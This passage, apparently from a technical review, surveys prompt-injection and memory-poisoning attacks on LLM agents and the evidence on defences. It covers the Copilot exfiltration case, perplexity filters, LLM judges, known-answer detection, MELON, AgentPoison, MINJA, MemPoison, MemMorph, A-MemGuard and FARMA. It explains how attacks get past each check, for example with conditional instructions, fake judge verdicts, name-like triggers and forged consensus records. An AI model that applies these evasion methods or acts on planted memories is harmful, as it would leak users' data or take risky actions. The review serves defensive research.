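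The attack then had to get past two more defences to send the data out. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used that form to place an image in the answer, with the stolen data in the image's address, so that the employee's program would send the data when it tried to load the image. The program blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed them from a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

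Aim's researchers reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. This single case shows that a carefully worded email could get past a commercial injection filter, but not how often the filter would have caught similar emails.

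Reddy and Gujral suggest, among other measures, that developers keep updating their detectors with known injection phrases. That would have helped little here, because the researchers had deliberately avoided such phrases. The flaws in the links and the trusted service were easier to fix, because a developer can specify which links a program may display and which addresses it may contact.

### Perplexity filters

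Automated searches often produce strings that no person would write, and a perplexity filter is meant to catch them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text *x* with tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, it is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

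A perplexity filter uses only one side of the idealised filter's comparison, namely how plausible the text is as language. A fluent attack, such as a polite request to send the tax return to a stranger, therefore passes however harmful it is. Some legitimate text, such as part numbers, computer code or a list of unusual names, is hard to predict, so the developer has to set the threshold high enough to let it through.

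Averaging perplexity over a long text also hides short odd passages. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish that have a perplexity of 8,000 on their own to a 180-token email with a perplexity of 20 raises the overall perplexity to only about 36. Developers can avoid this by scoring short stretches of text separately, but that doesn't help against an attack that is fluent throughout.

Zhan and colleagues set this filter's threshold just high enough to let through all of the original injections, which were in plain language. The filter then caught 65% of the attacks to which they had added strings from the GCG algorithm, which does not account for readability. It caught 1% of the attacks with strings from AutoDAN, an algorithm that builds its string from left to right and favours tokens that fit the preceding text.

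With the filter in place, the ASR against an agent running on Vicuna-7B rose from 24% with the GCG strings to 76% with the more readable ones. Against an agent running on Llama 3 8B, it rose from 22% to 61%. The attacker had to use a different algorithm, but these rates were higher than the 56% and 9% that plain injections had achieved without any defence.

An attacker who writes in ordinary sentences from the start doesn't need such an algorithm. The policy notes that Nasr and colleagues collected would presumably pass a perplexity filter without adaptation. Some developers also apply perplexity filters to the records stored in agents' memories, where the filters have the same weakness.

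### An LLM as judge

A developer can also show the text to an LLM and ask whether it contains an injection. This needs no training data, and an LLM can consider the meaning of a passage, while a small classifier may react to single words. The approach relies on the LLM being able to read hostile text without being influenced by it.

Zhan and colleagues used the agent's own model as the judge and asked it for a "yes" or "no". Vicuna-7B caught 34% of the original injections and Llama 3 8B caught 72%. They attributed the difference to Llama's greater ability and better safety training, so a current commercial model would probably do better on the same texts. After the attacker added a string that made "no" the most likely answer, the judges caught almost nothing. Because the judge and the agent were the same model, the attacker could optimise one string both to get a "no" from the judge and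 to make the agent follow the injection.

Finding such a string requires access to the model's parameters, but an attacker can also influence a judge in plain words. *WARD* (2026), a paper on filters for agents that browse the web, tested this by inserting fake verdicts into the attack text, so that the text targeted the judge as well as the agent. Many judges write their answer in a fixed format, which the attacker copies and fills in with a label such as "benign". Existing filters caught a much smaller share of attacks when the fake verdicts were added.

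WARD's developers trained their filter against attacks that adapt to it. They report that it held up well in further adaptive tests, including tests on question answering and code generation, which are very different from the web pages it was trained on. This is encouraging, but they also designed most of the tests, and researchers who set out to break a defence have usually found more weaknesses than its developers did.

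Even a judge that nobody can manipulate would struggle with the office-routine messages. It could compare an incoming email with the user's request, which a small classifier typically can't, and reject unrelated instructions. But these messages are written to pass that comparison by looking like steps in the user's own task. To catch them, the judge would need to know whether the company really has the policy they describe.

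### A secret key that the attacker does not need to know

The remaining two detectors run a model on the suspicious text and check whether the text changes what the model does, rather than looking at the wording. The attacker supposedly doesn't know the details of this test.

Known-answer detection, the secret-word test mentioned earlier, uses a model's susceptibility to injected instructions to detect them. The defender puts a random string, the secret key, into an instruction such as "repeat this key and ignore the following text", adds the suspicious text after it, and sends both to a separate detection model. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text instead.

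Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that, with an ordinary LLM as the detection model, the method had false positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks that an algorithm had optimised. Their remedy, also called DataSentinel, was to make the detection model *more* vulnerable, so that it would react to any injection. In training, they alternated between using an algorithm to find injections that fooled both the detection model and the application's own model, and adjusting the detection model to catch them. The false positive rate fell close to zero, and DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the existing attacks they tried.

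Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key, as in cryptography. They also noted that Data Sentinel worked less well when the attacker wanted the application to do its normal task but get it wrong, for instance by labeling an angry review as positive. In that case, the attacker's text can mislead the application without containing any instruction for the detection model to follow.

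Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a more basic problem. Write *g* for the detection model, *f* for the application's model, *k* for the key, *d*(*k*) for the instruction that contains it and *u* for the application's real instruction. The attacker needs a text *x* such that

*g*(*d*(*k*), *x*) = *k* and *f*(*u*, *x*) = the attacker's chosen output.

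The attacker can meet both conditions without knowing *k*. The detection model receives the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt, so the text only has to make the model follow the test's instruction when the prompt contains a test, and the attacker's instruction otherwise. Choudhary and colleagues wrote such texts by hand, without automated search or access to the model's parameters. In their most successful settings, the filter detected only 1.5% of the attacks, and the application carried out the attacker's task in up to 88% of cases.

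Changing a leaked key, the usual remedy in cryptography, does not help if the attacker does not need the key. Training the detection model to be more vulnerable helps the attacker, because the model then follows the attacker's conditional instructions more readily too.

Nasr and colleagues reached a similar result with reinforcement learning. They tested cases where the application was meant to judge a text's sentiment but the attacker wanted it to detect spam, and also the reverse. The attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Because the two tasks were different, the result falls outside the exception Liu and colleagues had named. In the example Nasr and colleagues print, the attacker blurred the difference between the tasks by describing sentiment as one of the clues for recognising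 spam.

### MELON's second run

MELON applies the idea of a hidden test to agents with tools. It first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. Then it runs the agent again on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise those outputs. Summarising doesn't require sending an email, for example, so if the agent makes the same call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the data.

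Let *A*(*u*, *d*) be the set of tool calls the agent makes when it has the request *u* and reads the data *d*, and let *u*₀ be the request for a summary. MELON raises an alarm if

*A*(*u*, *d*) ∩ *A*(*u*₀, *d*) ≠ ∅.

This works if an injection has the same effect whatever the user asked for. The attacker therefore wants a call that appears in the first set but not the second.

Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against MELON without including any information about how the defence worked. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of test cases, because some of the texts it tried happened to take effect only during the real task. The disguise as a prerequisite may help here, since a step supposedly needed to answer the user's question does not belong in a summary. When the researchers added a full description of MELON, the search soon produced texts that explicitly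 distinguished the real task from the summary, and the ASR rose to 95%.

MELON seems to have been harder to evade. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% succeeded with it, but it made hardly any difference with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Participants found 69 successful injections even though they did not know MELON was there. The defence also requires the application to run the model twice, and with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 58% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%.

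### Tests from 2026

The models behind the filters have changed considerably since these experiments. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, 2026) that static injections stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Human-written attacks from an earlier public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. An application built on one of these models may therefore resist far more attacks than the agents in Nasr and colleagues' study, even with the same filter.

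Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless found successful injections against every model they tested. They searched with a group of AI agents that shared notes, and the models were considerably less resistant when the attacking agents were more capable. They switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so the results concern the models alone. But the tool calls they chose as the attacker's goals are relevant to filters. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor.

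A filter trained to recognise harmful requests has little to detect in the text of a routine call, but a series of such calls can still cause harm. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine administration, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

Keeping a filter's scores secret protects it less than one might hope. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker that could see only the defended model's output and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Against strong defences, almost every early attempt failed, and the attacker tended to settle on the few texts that had worked and stop exploring. *PISmith* changed the training to keep the attempts varied and give extra weight to rare successes.

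That was enough to make the yes-or-no signal useful. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 examples from a single set of questions, and its attacks transferred to a benchmark of 13 datasets. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences and concluded that none could resist adaptive attacks without reducing the application's normal performance. This agrees with the AgentDojo results, where the filter that stopped the most attacks was also among those that reduced normal performance the most.

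*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. The attacker kept revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets hidden in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before the user received it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

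The developer in that experiment knew in advance which secrets had to stay hidden, so the check did not have to determine whether any text was malicious. The owner of an email assistant can use the same approach for a password or an account number. It offers less protection when the assistant sends a tax document to the wrong accountant, because the assistant is supposed to send that document to somebody.

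## How poisoned records pass checks on single memories

A memory check often has to predict, from a short note alone, what that note will cause weeks later in a conversation about something else. Yet many of the checks researchers have tested work like content filters. They score each record on its own for odd wording, signs of known attacks or anything a second model flags as suspicious, and the agent stores the record if it passes.

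### From a conversation to a stored note

Agents with long-term memory typically retrieve old notes before a session and write new ones after it. *MemoryDojo*, which runs five open-source memory systems on the same series of tasks, expresses this cycle as two functions. If *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session, *x*ₜ the user's new request and *h*ₜ the full history of the new session, then

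retrieved notes = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) and *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *h*ₜ).

The function *U* covers several steps. In *extraction*, an LLM reads the finished session, including any emails or web pages the agent opened, and selects facts that seem worth keeping. In *rewriting*, it turns each fact into a short, self-contained note and may merge it with an older one. In *storage*, an embedding model converts the note into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The details vary between systems. For example, Mem0 stores separate facts, while A-MEM links its notes to one another.

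The function *ρ* is the *retrieval* step. The agent converts the user's request into a vector *q* as well, compares it with the vector *m* of each note, and fetches the few notes that score highest. The usual score is cosine similarity,

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the last step, *use*, the agent puts the retrieved notes into the model's prompt next to the request.

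Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. In this invented example they have three, which stand roughly for tax, sending documents and travel.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request for help with a tax return | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| The stranger's planted note on where to send tax documents | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| The user's own note on deducting a business trip | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
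| The user's own note on aircraft seats | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The planted note ranks first because it is the most relevant. The ranking doesn't depend on who wrote the text behind a note, so the stranger gets a high rank just by writing about the right subject.

All five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* were susceptible to poisoning, though to very different degrees. The researchers had an LLM revise the malicious text after trial runs in a separate environment, using a description of the memory system and feedback on what had survived. This raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. They also found that poison can spread within a memory. An agent that acts on a planted note may record its own action as a new memory, so deleting the original note would not remove all of the poison.

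### Four ways to get a record written

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which content enters an agent's memory. In the simplest, a web page or email contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. In the second, the developer sets a standing policy of saving useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.

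The third channel is compaction, in which the agent summarises its history because its context is full or the session has ended. Repeated claims look important to the summariser, so an attacker can repeat a claim and make the text long enough to trigger a summary. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. If the task included a malicious step, the procedure will too, and every later run without an error seems to confirm that the step belongs there.

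Some attacks on these channels contain a recognisable command to store something, but those the study calls *weak-signal* attacks do not. One example is a guide to an office network that describes re-entering one's password on a certain website as standard practice. Another is a made-up report of how somebody solved a past task. The agent stores such text because it looks like the kind of information the agent has instructions to keep.

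The researchers tested four prompt injection filters on both kinds of attack. They then retrained or adapted three of the filters using examples of memory poisoning.

| Filter | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
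| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |

They conclude that the weakness is structural, because a filter cannot recognise a payload that looks like legitimate content. But retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks, so these texts did differ from legitimate ones in some way a classifier could learn. The retrained filter still missed more than half of them, and these were static attacks that nobody had adjusted to it.

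The agent's design also made a large difference. The study ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. It counted an attack as successful if it wrote to memory, whether or not the write caused harm later. Attacks succeeded 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes, which has a more permissive policy on what to save. For false facts like the one in the network guide, the rates were 8% on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes.

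Of the poisoned records that entered memory, 17% affected OpenClaw's behaviour in a later session, compared with 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes places its saved memory in the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. An agent that remembers less and looks things up less often is harder to poison, but its memory is also less useful to its owner. The figures come from a single model, and in several domains the agent received the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted, a label that a real email would not have.

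### Attackers who can write to the store

Early research on memory poisoning often skipped the steps that write records to memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could put records directly into the store, for instance because the agent used an outside retrieval service or pages that anyone can edit. They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the embedding model.

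Each planted record pairs a normal request, with a trigger phrase added, with a harmful response. For a driving agent, the response might be a sudden stop. The attacker then searches for a trigger phrase that minimises

−(average distance of triggered requests from ordinary ones) + *λ* · (average distance of triggered requests from their own centre),

where distances are between vectors and *λ* sets the balance. The first term pushes requests with the trigger into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, and the second packs them closely together. The planted records contain the trigger too, so they sit in the same region and become the nearest neighbours of any request that includes it. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere and retrieve legitimate records. Two further conditions keep the phrase readable and make sure that the records lead to the harmful action.

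Chen and colleagues tested the attack on agents for driving, question answering and health records. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. The agents retrieved them for 82% of triggered requests, and the attack succeeded from end to end in 63%. Normal performance fell by less than 1%. Similarity search therefore works well for an attacker who has already planted records, but the attacker must also get the trigger phrase into the victim's request.

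### Attackers who can only ask questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker needs neither write access nor a special phrase. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might reuse its answers to one doctor when it helps another. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

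The attacker can't write to the agent's memory directly, so they get the agent to write the poisoned record itself. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent follows the explanation and stores the question together with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter explanations. These still work because the agent retrieves its earlier records as examples to follow, and eventually the attacker can leave the explanation out. The final record consists of an ordinary question and an answer that looks up the wrong patient. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves that record and copies its reasoning.

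Across three types of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the corrupted reasoning. The agents then answered an average of 76.8% of later victims' questions with corrupted reasoning. This attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 57% on one set of health records to 99% for a shopping agent.

Dong and colleagues argue that filtering records by vector fails because malicious and legitimate records are thoroughly mixed in the vector space. By contrast, AgentPoison's records lie apart from the rest, which helps the attacker get them retrieved but might also make them easier to detect. Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to examine each incoming query. With a prompt that described the patient swap, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on one set of health records and 130 of 135 on another, but none of the attacks on the shopping agent or on an agent that answered quiz questions. With a general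 prompt to flag any potential risk, it caught some attacks on every agent, including 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate queries on one set of health records.

A developer who knows which false claim to expect can catch it, at least until the attacker rewords it. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic attack, though Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack another user's account.

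### Surviving extraction and rewriting

AgentPoison and MINJA are both designed for agents that store text as it arrives. Many current memory systems extract and rewrite text first, and *MemPoison* shows how much this disrupts the older attacks. An extractor may drop AgentPoison's trigger as irrelevant, store the trigger and the payload as separate notes, or reword the trigger. It also tends to split up MINJA's long chains of reasoning. (Gao and colleagues use the name MemPoison for separate work on records that become harmful in combination.)

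The researchers designed an attack to get through these steps. They start with a sentence that joins trigger and payload so closely that neither makes sense without the other, which makes the extractor more likely to keep them in one note. They then use three objectives to search for a trigger. Let *E*(*x*) be the vector of a text *x* that contains the trigger, *μ* the average of such vectors, *c* the centre of a cluster of legitimate notes and *δ* a chosen safety distance.

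- To get the trigger *kept verbatim*, the search minimises −log P(name), where P(name) is the probability that a language tool labels the trigger as the name of a person, place or organisation. An LLM that rewrites a note will usually leave names alone.
- To get the note *retrieved on cue*, it minimises ‖*E*(*x*) − *μ*‖², so that all texts with the trigger have similar vectors and a request containing it finds the planted note.
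- To keep the note *dormant otherwise*, it minimises max(0, *δ* − ‖*E*(*x*) − *c*‖), a penalty for coming closer than *δ* to legitimate notes. Ordinary requests then retrieve ordinary notes.

In the main tests, the researchers filled each agent's memory with 2,000 legitimate notes and planted one poisoned note in a single exchange. They then asked 100 questions containing the trigger. The ASR is the share of these questions where the agent's answer followed the payload. The table gives the results for a general personal assistant.

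| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored as it arrives | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-MEM | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

Results were similar for medical and financial agents. Removing the joining sentence made the attack fail completely on Mem0, because the agent retrieved a note that contained the trigger but not the payload. Without the pressure to resemble a name, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 68%.

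The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks. Dong and colleagues planted MINJA's records through 10 to 15 questions for each target, and shortened each one in several steps, whereas the standard test here allowed only one poisoned note. *MemPoison* reports that both older attacks got their records retrieved more reliably when they could plant several. Still, AgentPoison and MINJA almost always failed on LangMem and Mem0, which suggests that extraction and rewriting stop attacks that aren't designed to survive them. An attacker who plans for these steps can succeed about as often as if they were absent.

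The attack works only if the later request contains its trigger, an invented name that few people would type by chance. The researchers suggest that an attacker could hide the name in a document the user asks the agent to summarise, or send it to the user in a phishing message. The stranger in the email example has an easier task, because the user will mention tax anyway.

### Strict limits on odd wording

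In the *MemPoison* experiments, a perplexity filter checked each note before it was stored. The researchers lowered the filter's limit in stages and also measured how many ordinary questions the agent answered correctly.

| Highest perplexity allowed | ASR | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 86% |
| 150 | 87% | 85% |
| 100 | 66% | 78% |
| 75 | 40% | 71% |

At the strictest setting, the filter stopped AgentPoison completely and cut the new attack's success rate to 40%. But it also discarded many legitimate notes, so the agent answered only 71% of ordinary questions correctly. The new attack's three objectives do not include low perplexity, so an attacker who added it as a fourth would probably succeed more often.

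A second defence used another LLM to paraphrase every note before storage and every request before retrieval. This reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but the new attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the paraphrasing model, because paraphrasers also don't change names.

### A model that decides what to store

The same researchers then attacked Hermes through its normal chat window. They presented a harmful medical recommendation, with the trigger, as the user's own preference. In a new session, they asked medical questions that contained the trigger. The results depended heavily on the model behind the agent.

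| Model running Hermes | Poisoned note stored | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Three other models, Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, stored the note and followed it every time.

Claude Opus 4.6 had done much worse in an earlier test, where 88% of attacks succeeded. In that test, a separate memory system chose and wrote the notes, and Claude only answered questions using what the system retrieved. In Hermes, the model that answers the questions also decides what to save. The researchers think safety training helps a model refuse to store harmful content, but helps much less once that content comes back as one of its own memories.

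The storage figures support this explanation. With Claude, Hermes stored the note in only a fifth of attempts, but the ASR was more than half the storage rate, so a stored note was often effective. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the memory system and the subject of the payload, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. The attack also didn't adapt to Claude's refusals. A model has a reason to refuse a dangerous medical recommendation but not a note about where an accountant likes to receive documents.

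### Records that an LLM auditor accepts

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe planted records meant to take effect without a trigger. The attacker tries to make an agent choose a risky tool over a safe one that would also address the problem. For instance, an agent looking after a server might shut it down instead of first reading its logs. The attacker plants three records, one written as a technical fact, one as a report on a past incident and one as a company policy. None contains an instruction to use a particular tool, but together they make the risky tool look like the sensible choice.

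The attacker uses an LLM to generate questions the agent might face in such a situation, then rewrites the records until their vectors lie close to those questions. The search discards any wording above a perplexity limit. It also passes candidates through a copy of the memory system and then tests them on a local copy of the agent. A real attacker could do this with an open-source agent but perhaps not with a proprietary one.

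With 300 legitimate records in memory, the agent chose the risky tool in 51% to 86% of safety-critical tasks across ten models and three benchmarks. This attack success rate (ASR) fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points when the attacker planted the poisoned records through conversation instead of writing them directly. Zhang and colleagues also tested three memory checks that each examined records for signs of an attack.

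| Memory check | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6% |
| Trained classifier | 69.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 65.8% |
| LLM auditor | 54.9% |

The auditor, a separate LLM instructed to flag suspicious entries, did best. It can assess what a record means, so it may have flagged some for giving reckless advice. But like an LLM that judges incoming email, it can't confirm that the incident or the policy is real. The attack still succeeded in more than half of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't tune the records to evade the auditor, so an attacker who used its verdicts as feedback would probably do better. Their main results also omit how many legitimate records the auditor and the other checks rejected.

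The attack works partly because its records seem to come from separate sources that agree with each other. When all three records were of the same kind, such as three incident reports, the attack success rate fell from 78.6% to 59.4%. Checking one record at a time can't reveal that all three recommend the same dangerous step, which is one reason some defences compare records with each other.

### Legitimate memories as a defence

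An agent that has been in use for a while has many legitimate memories, which compete with the planted ones for retrieval. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how this competition affects MINJA in a health-record agent. They started with either an empty memory or six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. Dong and colleagues had run a similar test with larger numbers. In both studies, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test questions that the agent answered with the wrong patient's data, or with the attacker's chosen medicine or product.

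| Test of MINJA | Legitimate queries or records | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0, then 6 | 62%, then 7% |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0, then 6 | 53%, then 0% |
| Dong and colleagues, health records (MIMIC-III) | 25, then 100 | 69%, then 31% |
| Dong and colleagues, health records (eICU) | 25, then 100 | 96%, then 89% |
| Dong and colleagues, shopping | 25, then 100 | 99%, then 98% |

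Sunil and colleagues conclude that MINJA would struggle against a real hospital system with millions of records, but their test was narrow, covering one pair of patients and one question. Their attacker sent only two malicious queries before the test question, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 per target and shortened them further. The agent in Sunil and colleagues' test compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. This favours short, plain questions about the right patient over malicious ones that still contain an explanation.

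The two studies are consistent if the effect depends on the number of legitimate records that resemble the victim's question rather than the total number. Six legitimate records were enough when two concerned the same patient. Dong and colleagues suggest that in MIMIC-III, even legitimate records about other patients can crowd out the planted ones, because the questions are short and similar across patients. On the other two datasets, a hundred legitimate queries made little difference.

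An attacker can avoid this competition by choosing a trigger that no legitimate record resembles. In the *MemPoison* tests, the agent still retrieved the single planted note for over 95% of triggered questions when its memory held 7,000 legitimate notes. MemMorph, which has no trigger, is affected more. Its attack success rate fell to 43% with 2,000 legitimate records, which is still high for three records planted once.

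The protection also weakens when the agent retrieves more records at a time. Sunil and colleagues raised the number from three to ten, and the attack success rate rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% with Llama. The agent was now retrieving planted records that had ranked too low to be in the top three.

### Trust scores

Sunil and colleagues also built a memory check that gives each record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combines a model's assessment of the record, tests for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases, and a comparison to the correct answer in the dataset, which a deployed agent would rarely have. The agent stores only records with high scores, and the scores fall with age so that old poisoned records gradually lose influence. Dong and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker can get around this decay by planting the record shortly before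 the victim's question.

In a run with GPT-4o-mini, the check scored all 23 candidate records at 0.4 or lower and rejected them, including the legitimate ones. No poisoned records got in, but the agent had no long-term memory to use.

In a run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the check accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted record scored exactly 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less, so no threshold could have separated the accepted poisoned records from the legitimate ones. The same model ran both the agent and the check, so an explanation that worked on one could easily work on the other. The implementation may also have been at fault, because the 54 poisoned records contained a label that was on the check's own list of suspicious phrases.

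Sunil and colleagues say the result filters for confidence rather than security. They suggest using a database that the agent cannot change to check any claim that a patient's data has moved. The hospital's own records would show whether the data had moved, however convincing the note sounds.

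## How attacks defeat checks that compare memories

Some memory checks compare a record with others on the same subject and discard the one that does not fit. For example, a note giving an accountant's address looks ordinary by itself but stands out next to four older notes that agree on a different address. The agent needs no outside database, because its own legitimate memories provide the comparison. But the method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are legitimate, and that a poisoned one leads to a different conclusion from theirs.

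### How A-MemGuard finds the odd one out

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence of this kind. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves several related memories, four in most of the paper's tests. A-MemGuard then uses an LLM to work out what answer each memory would lead to on its own. The LLM writes out the steps as a chain of names and relationships, which Wei and colleagues call a reasoning path.

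Another LLM call acts as a judge. It identifies the reasoning most paths share and labels each path as consistent or inconsistent with it. The agent then answers without the memories that led to the inconsistent paths. In an example from the paper, a planted memory contains an instruction for a quiz agent to convert its answer into a different letter whenever the question contains a certain word. The judge rejects this memory because the conversion has nothing to do with the question. It also rejects a legitimate memory that is related to the question but does not answer it.

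A-MemGuard also keeps a separate store of lessons, meant to stop the agent from treating its own past errors as precedents. It turns each rejected path into a short warning. Before later actions, it looks for past cases with a similar planned action, even if the original request was different, and adds their warnings to the prompt.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a formula. They converted each path into a vector *e*ᵢ and measured its distance from the average of all *k* paths:

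distance = 1 − sim(*e*ᵢ, *ē*), where *ē* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ.

In a test on an agent for health records, this version never brought the final attack success rate below 72%. Attackers could also exploit the formula by adding more poisoned paths, because these are included in the average and move it towards the attacker's answer.

### What the 95% figure measures

*A-MemGuard*'s ICML 2026 abstract reports that the defence cuts attack success rates (ASR) by over 95%. The detailed results in the 2025 paper show where a figure of that size comes from. ASR here is the share of attacked test questions on which the attack either got poisoned records through retrieval or changed the final result. The ranges cover two models and, for AgentPoison, also two retrieval systems.

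| Test | ASR without defence | ASR with A-MemGuard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison on health records, retrieval | 100% | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| AgentPoison on health records, final result | 100% | 6–36% | 64–94% |
| AgentPoison on question answering, final result | 28–54% | 18–43% | 11–36% |
| MINJA on quiz questions, final result | 63–67% | 23–26% | 62–63% |

The reduction exceeds 95% for retrieval on health records but is smaller for every final result in the table. The final rate may include wrong results that the agent would have produced anyway, which would explain why it can be so much higher than the retrieval rate.

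A-MemGuard still did much better than checks on single records. In both tests on health records with GPT-4o-mini, the final ASR was 100% with an LLM auditor, compared with 36% and 13% with A-MemGuard. Its comparison step roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used. Accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points on ordinary health-record questions but mostly rose on general questions.

The 2025 paper tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison, MINJA and an existing set of misinformation attacks on groups of cooperating agents. None of the attackers knew about A-MemGuard, so by the standard that Nasr and colleagues applied to content filters, the results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

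Wei and colleagues extracted the relationships between people, places and things from legitimate and malicious records, and found that the two groups shared less than 1% of them. This is one reason to expect the defence to hold up, but nobody had written the malicious records to resemble their neighbours. Two groups of legitimate records might also share few relationships, because a relationship counted as shared only if the same one appeared in both groups.

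### Forging the majority

An attacker who knows that the defence discards outliers can plant so many forged records that they are no longer outliers. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack called FARMA to do this by forging records of the agent's own past reasoning. For example, a hospital's agent might normally check patient data before importing it. The attacker forges records in which an earlier system has already checked data from the same source, so the agent imports the data unchecked.

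The attacker begins with three such records, written in neutral language and in the format the agent uses for its own notes. Later records cite the earlier ones as precedent, and each adds to the number of past cases. The added records make the agent more likely to retrieve at least one forged record, make the claim appear to have a track record, and turn the forged records into the consensus that A-MemGuard protects. Karamchandani and colleagues report that FARMA defeats A-MemGuard and succeeds in up to 100% of trials against agents with no defence.

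FARMA assumes an attacker with considerable access, who can write to the agent's memory repeatedly, for instance through a compromised plug-in or a store that several users share, and can label the forged records as verified and as the agent's own. A stranger who only sends emails can do neither directly. But FARMA's attacker cannot watch the agent run or read its memory, so the attack works without feedback from the target.

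Karamchandani and colleagues also propose a defence, SENTINEL, which returns to checking records one at a time. It uses string matching and simple scores to look for structural signs of forgery. It reduced FARMA's success rate to as low as 0% and blocked none of 326 legitimate records. However, they leave defending against a fully informed attacker to future work. An attacker who knew the scoring rules could presumably write records that avoid these signs.

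### Answering from each passage separately

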